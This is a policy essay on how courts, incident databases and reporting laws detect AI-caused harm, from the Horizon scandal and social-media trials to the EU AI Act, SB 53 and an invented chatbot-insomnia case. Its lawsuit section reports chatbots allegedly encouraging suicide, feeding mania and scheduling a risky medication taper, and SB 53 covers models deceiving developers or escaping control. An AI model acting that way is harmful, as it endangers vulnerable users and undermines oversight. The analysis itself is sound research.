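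The California Supreme Court took another approach to asbestos in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). A cancer patient need only show that a company's product was a substantial factor in the patient's risk of developing cancer, without identifying whose fibres started the disease.

Both rules solve the problem of several possible defendants. They would help someone who had used three chatbots and could not tell which one had kept her awake, though the market-share rule suits identical pills better than chatbots that behave differently. Neither rule would help her show that any chatbot caused her insomnia. Proving cause was easier with DES and asbestos because some of the cancers they cause are very rare without them, whereas insomnia is common.

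Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability of causation. If full damages for a case of chronic insomnia were $10,000, each of the 5.1 million claimants would get $196 and the company would pay $1 billion, which equals full damages for the 100,000 cases it caused. But most of the money would go to people it had not harmed. The total would also depend on a relative risk that researchers can barely measure, and the company would owe nothing if the true figure were 1.00.

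A mass settlement can have a similar effect. Merck won most of the Vioxx cases that went to trial, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle tens of thousands of others.

### The Post Office and its computers

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software sometimes made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people on evidence from Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. Some went to prison, and many others lost their businesses or homes.

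In each case, it was easy to deny that the computer was at fault. Money does go missing from shops, so blaming the computer sounded like an excuse for theft. Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having such problems, and each court saw only one branch's accounts.

The law made it harder to challenge the software. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster had little chance of finding that evidence, because Fujitsu held the records of known errors. Some people pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, and their convictions made the system look more reliable.

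The rise in prosecutions didn't prove that Horizon was faulty, since a better accounting system would also catch more thieves. Proof came after sub-postmasters found each other. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and a former sub-postmaster, Alan Bates, helped to set up a campaign group. Later, 555 people sued together, which gave them enough money for lawyers and experts and forced the Post Office to disclose error logs. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

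The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more at once. It took about 20 years to establish in court that the software was at fault.

The same thing could happen to people accused of benefit fraud or exam cheating because of an AI system's output, if each has to fight alone and the supplier has the only records. Pooling would help less in the insomnia case. Horizon's errors left traces in particular accounts, so experts with the logs could check what had gone wrong. A group of chatbot users could share the cost of a study and prove general causation, but they could not tell from any log which of them would have slept well without the chatbot.

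### Social media on trial

The first of the Los Angeles trials over social media addiction ended in March 2026. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from the age of 9 (PBS News' *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). She blamed the platforms for worsening her anxiety, depression and other problems. The judge had already allowed 10 of the claimants' 11 experts on general causation to testify (Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025)). The judge found their methods sound enough for a jury to hear, but did not rule on whether their conclusions were right.

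The jurors in K.G.M.'s case answered a series of yes-or-no questions and did not have to estimate the probability that the platforms had harmed her. They found that Meta's negligent design or operation of Instagram was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm, and that its failure to warn users was too (Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026). Under California's standard instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause (Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *Proposed Changes to California Asbestos Jury Instructions on Causation*). A defendant can't escape responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor (Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, 2025).

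This standard suits harms with several causes, but jurors still had to imagine K.G.M.'s life without the platforms. According to the law firm Barclay Damon, Meta's lawyer asked them whether anything would be different "if you took Instagram away". *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) reports that critics of the verdict pointed out that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child.

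The jurors also had to separate the design of the platforms from what K.G.M. saw on them. A federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the judge told jurors that they could hold the companies responsible only for features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. No experiment had randomly assigned K.G.M. to use Instagram without endless scrolling. The jury judged her case from testimony and did not estimate how many other teenagers the feature has harmed.

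Internal documents were an important part of her case. According to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, one Instagram message described the company as "basically pushers", and a YouTube strategy memo said that to "win big with teens", YouTube had to attract them as "tweens". Such documents are good evidence of what employees wanted or feared, but weaker evidence that the products caused harm, because an employee can call the company a pusher without having measured its effect on anyone's health.

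The jury awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July, arguing that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). YouTube appealed a week later. The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. Two teenagers settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube before the trial and with Snap in November, after jury selection had begun, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

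States have won far larger sums. A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta the day before the K.G.M. verdict, and Meta said it would appeal. In August Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, which ended a trial in Oakland (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The states accused Meta of breaking consumer protection laws, partly by hiding risks it knew about (NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*).

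A state that sues for deception avoids much of the difficulty of proving specific causation, because it can prove that a company misled the public without proving which child became depressed as a result. If the chatbot company had hidden a study linking late-night use to insomnia, a state might be able to sue over the concealment, but not if the company had never studied the link.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

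In January 2026, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits. One was from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a judge had refused to dismiss her case, but it settled before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused his death. Companies settle to avoid cost, publicity and risk, so a settlement is little evidence either way.

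OpenAI faces a growing number of suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August and quoted at length from his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In June 2026 a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

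Cause will probably be easier to prove in some of these cases than in others. In another suit from October, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medication before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Doctors know that stopping such drugs can cause fatal seizures, so the main questions would be what ChatGPT wrote and whether she followed it. A chatbot's role in mania is harder to prove, because bipolar disorder can cause mania on its own. A transcript might show the user's thinking becoming more extreme after each reply, or that he was already manic when he opened the app.

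Claimants against chatbot companies may have an advantage that K.G.M. lacked, because Section 230 generally covers what other people post, and a chatbot writes its own replies. If courts accept that distinction, jurors could consider the chatbot's words as a cause without having to separate their effects from those of the design.

### What lawsuits reveal and which harms they miss

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no researcher could obtain, as the K.G.M. and Horizon cases showed. It also produces a detailed history of one person that usage logs lack, including medical records and testimony from people who knew them. In a chatbot case, the transcript adds the exact wording and time of every message.

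But a collection of such cases can't show how common the harm is. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would die by suicide in a year even if the product had no effect, and many of them would probably have mentioned their distress to it. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 2%, there would be about 2,000 more or fewer deaths. Several dozen lawsuits are compatible with either effect, because suicides that ChatGPT prevented don't lead to lawsuits.

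The cases that reach court are also unusual. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases built from news reports contain too many acute, dramatic events and too few chronic, diffuse ones. Lawsuits probably have the same bias, partly because of money. US injury lawyers commonly take a share of the award instead of a fee, so they need cases where damages are high and the cause looks clear. A $10,000 insomnia claim with a 2% probability of causation would not pay for one expert witness. Claimants may also have to let the defence examine other painful parts of their lives. In April the judge in Los Angeles allowed the companies to present evidence of alternative causes such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

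Settlements can keep the most useful evidence private, since companies often pay partly to avoid a public trial. A state that settles with an AI company could insist that the company release its internal studies and give independent researchers access to its usage data. The researchers could then look for milder harms that nobody had sued over.

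## Incident databases and reporting laws

Reporting a harm is easier than suing over it, because someone only has to notice the harm and write it down, without paying lawyers or proving who caused it. Incident databases could therefore contain many harms that never reach a court, and new laws in Europe and the United States require some AI companies to file reports whether or not anyone sues. But nearly all of these databases and laws cover specific events, and a harm like the insomnia may never produce one.

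### What counts as an incident

Researchers commonly use three public databases. The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in news articles and other documents, which editors review. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions and checks them by hand. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort through news coverage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the three databases' definitions.

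| Database | What counts as an incident | Harm that nearly happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged event that harmed people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Included |
| OECD monitor | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm | Listed separately, as a hazard |
| AIAAIC repository | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Included |

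The word "sudden" in AIAAIC's definition rules out almost every slow harm. The OECD's definition is much broader, since a chatbot that disturbs people's sleep for years could count as a "circumstance". But the OECD monitor starts from clusters of news articles about the same event, so it records a harm only if journalists write about it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the monitor also processes articles in four-day windows. A story that develops over months can therefore be recorded as several incidents, which is one reason the monitor had 9,218 incidents in 2026 when the AI Incident Database had 1,460.

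Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. A lower chance of passing each step greatly reduces the chance of passing all six. To use invented figures, if an acute harm had a 90% chance of passing each step, about half of such harms would reach the database. If a slow harm had a 30% chance, about 1 in 1,400 would. Mengesha and colleagues give a plausible example of a harm that would go unrecorded: a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes, nobody can afford to pursue it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

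The AI Incident Database also relies on a small group of contributors. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named people. Most of them submit articles they happen to read, so the database will usually miss harms that journalists haven't covered.

Projects that build on these databases have the same gap. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every entry in the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale rates individual incidents and so does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. The tracker could therefore show little economic harm even if AI had reduced the hiring of young workers.

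The databases may give the wrong impression of who gets hurt. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. They suggest that cumulative harms, including addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users. If so, counting those harms would raise users' share of the people hurt.

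### Harms to children

An October 2026 study by Jiao and colleagues shows what gets through these filters. They collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed a child, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They gave each incident one code for the harm to the individual child and another for any wider harm.

Sexualised images and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69. The researchers never used several of the available codes for gradual harms, including desensitisation, erosion of trust in public information and declining quality of services.

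Those zeros arise partly because each incident gets only one code of each kind, so a gradual harm goes uncoded whenever the same report describes something more visible. Jiao and colleagues also note that their ranking is of public reports. They think dependency and subtle persuasion are under-reported because these harms build up in private and seldom produce anything a journalist or court would record. The 79 cases of addiction show that a slow harm can still be recorded. It probably helps that addiction has a familiar name and that parents have started to sue over it.

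### Checking the counts against mandatory reports

Even for harms that do reach a database, the number of entries is hard to interpret, because it depends on three things at once:

entries = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone records

If the number of entries in an incident database doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it. Researchers can seldom tell which, because nobody has a complete count of incidents to compare with the database.

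Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads in California have to report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They also report how many miles their cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports, month by month, with the entries on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database.

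The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Late reporting does not explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation. The sample is small, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3, but even 0.3 is weak.

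Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", using each set of data separately. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although California recorded at least one collision every month.

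The paper gives the comparison period as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The correlation would be statistically insignificant with either number. More importantly, the two sources measure different things. The state counts minor scrapes that no newspaper would cover, and the database appears to include some crashes outside California and some cars under human supervision. The result therefore shows that the number of entries is not a reliable guide to the trend in collisions, even though each collision has a date, a place and a damaged car, but it doesn't show that the database misses serious crashes.

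The text of the reports was more useful than the count. Abraham and colleagues could identify from the text when Waymo's cars first appeared in the record, when its competitor Cruise expanded and when Cruise withdrew. They didn't use the state's data, but they already knew the industry's history, so it was not a blind test.

### A rise that never became an outbreak

Abraham and colleagues applied similar methods to 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for media attention and for the availability of deepfake tools, which they estimated from the popularity of eight GitHub projects. The adjusted figure rose in March 2022 and stayed up for the remaining 43 months, averaging 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run level. It did not cross the outbreak threshold of two standard deviations in any of those months.

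An official watching for an outbreak would have waited three and a half years while deepfake incidents became routine. A cumulative sum chart would have suited this gradual rise better.

The evidence that the rise lasted is stronger than the evidence for when it began. The raw counts stayed near zero until 2023, so a break in early 2022 depends on few incidents and on the adjustments. The researchers also found the break by looking back over the whole series, which is easier than spotting it at the time. GitHub popularity is a rough proxy for use, so the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk to any one person.

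People are eager for findings from incident databases. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model. Four days later, the *Guardian* reported the claim as the finding of a "study".

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm in a case where no mandatory reports exist. They asked in how many US conversations a user sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

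The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individual people. Three others described safety tests, and three were general accounts, such as a report on OpenAI's own statistics. Mengesha and colleagues therefore used the entries only as a minimum and estimated the totals from other sources.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
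| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

On these estimates, total harm rose because use tripled, even though each conversation became less likely to go badly. Database entries rose sixfold, so someone who looked only at the database might have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. Most of that increase would come from reporting, which rose from 0.8 to 3 entries per million harmful conversations.

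The estimates depend on some large assumptions:

- OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users, published in October 2025, applies to every month of both years and to every company's chatbot.
- Each of those users has one relevant conversation a week.
- About 18% of users are in the United States, as for ChatGPT.
- Chatbots gave an undesirable reply in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

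The whole improvement comes from the last assumption. Mengesha and colleagues took those percentages from OpenAI's tests of its own models on especially difficult conversations, so the rates in ordinary conversations were probably lower. If other companies improved more slowly than OpenAI, the fall in harm per conversation would be smaller. The figures count bad replies and don't measure how many people were hurt by them.

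Annual totals also hide a decline in the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, US users had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024. The weekly number peaked in July 2025 and had fallen back to about 29,000 by December, although total harm for 2025 was well above that for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and a fall within one period.

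They allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. With those margins, they found a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while exposure rose, a 10% probability that both were rising, and a 32% probability that the data could not settle it. That confidence is sensible for estimates that rely on so many figures from other sources.

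### What the laws require

Three laws require AI companies to report incidents, but each law's definition of an incident excludes most slow harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction had a mandatory reporting scheme specifically for AI as of May 2026.

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, so near misses do not count. Sidhu and colleagues list these harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

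The European Commission's *Article 73*, in a version that includes amendments up to July 2026, sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company that provides a high-risk AI system must report an incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of infrastructure.

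The 15 days run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, not from when a causal link is proven. This helps less than it seems to with slow harms, because an incident is "serious" only if the AI system led to the harm, and a company that has never looked for a link can plausibly claim that it was not aware of any incident. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft guidance accepts an indirect link, with an incorrect medical analysis as an example. That would help when an AI error leads a doctor to make a mistake, but someone still has to find the indirect link.

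Another part of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to analyse the data. The clause on fundamental rights is more promising than the others because it does not require a death, an injury or a sudden event. If a hiring tool broke discrimination law by rejecting slightly more women every month, the pattern could count as a serious incident once someone found it.

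Article 73 also limits what makers of medical devices must report under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. If AI gradually weakened doctors' ability to find growths in the bowel, any duty to report it would have to come from medical device law.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception can be reportable before anyone is hurt, so the law is broader than the EU's in that respect.

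The law's definition of catastrophic risk has the same "single incident" limit as OpenAI's governance framework, so it would probably also exclude deaths spread over many places and months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended Act adopts California's definition instead, so it has the same gap.

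| Law | Who reports | Would the invented insomnia count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Only if the chatbot is high-risk, the harm is serious and someone finds a likely link |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No, because no single incident causes it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | No, for the same reason |

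*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* uses ten real and constructed cases to test eight criteria for escalating an incident. It identifies two flaws in current rules, including those of the EU and California. The rules assess incidents one at a time, so they miss harms that emerge as incidents accumulate. They are also written for separate events, so they do not fit an ongoing condition, such as psychological harm from continued use of a chatbot.

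Even the reports companies do file may not help outside researchers. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the two American laws do not require public disclosure either.

### Why reporting is still worth having

A reporting system can find harms that nobody thought to test for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its first argument for such a system. A regulator can ask for reports of any damage to health, property or finances without listing every possible cause in advance. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* argues similarly that many risks become apparent only after release, as happened with thalidomide.

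People also notice problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents.

Reporting is also fairly cheap. Companies pay only when something goes wrong, and the government doesn't have to monitor every product continuously. It does have to read the reports, however, and Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that ten years of mandatory cyber-incident reporting in the United States would cost billions of dollars. They also warn that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

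None of this solves the problem of harms that victims don't recognise. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that detecting some incidents with diffuse effects depends entirely on reports from the people affected. That works if those people suspect AI. Suppose one in every 1,000 people with insomnia reported it to a regulator, whatever they thought the cause was. The chatbot would raise the expected number of reports from 5,000 to 5,100, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 70. A news story that made people 2% more likely to report would raise the expected number by the same amount as the chatbot.

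### How to widen the rules

Researchers disagree about how much companies should have to report. Some want every incident included, partly because harms that look insignificant separately can be severe together. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow set of harms and expand it later, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried the important reports. Narrow criteria leave out slow harm, but broad ones would bring in millions of reports of ordinary insomnia, about 98% of them unrelated to the chatbot.

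Summary figures avoid some of this. A company could report each quarter how many users were active after two in the morning and how many complaints mentioned sleep, without filing anything about individuals. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* proposes tolerance-based monitoring, an idea from financial regulation. In a version for chatbots, a regulator might set an acceptable level for late-night use and require an investigation whenever a company exceeded it, without anyone having to prove harm first. Choosing the level would be difficult, since a limit set too low would trigger constant investigations and one set too high would never trigger any.

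Reports of near misses would provide evidence before anyone was hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. For example, a company might find that a new version of its chatbot keeps test users awake, and withdraw it before launch. Companies will be reluctant to volunteer such cases if regulators can punish them for doing so. In aviation, NASA partly addresses this problem by collecting confidential safety reports on the regulator's behalf.

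Regulators also need to know how much people use a product. California's collision reports were informative because companies also reported mileage. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* argues that no major regulator has a method for turning counts of AI-related events into rates, even in health care. A chatbot company could supply the number of users and their hours of use from its existing logs. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for independent verification of data on AI harms. Verification would matter for usage figures because a company could make its product look safer by overstating how much people use it.

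Developers can't supply these figures for models that people download and run themselves. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore recommends that New York collect reports from across the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy such models. It also recommends making reporting cost less and follow common standards. Those standards would have to specify, for example, whether a harm spread over 100,000 people counts as one incident or 100,000.

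For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys and platform data instead of incident reports. A health agency could add a few questions about chatbot use to a survey that already asks about sleep, and get both the number of people affected and the number exposed from the same source. The survey would still need a very large sample to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1%, but it would not depend on anyone filing a report.
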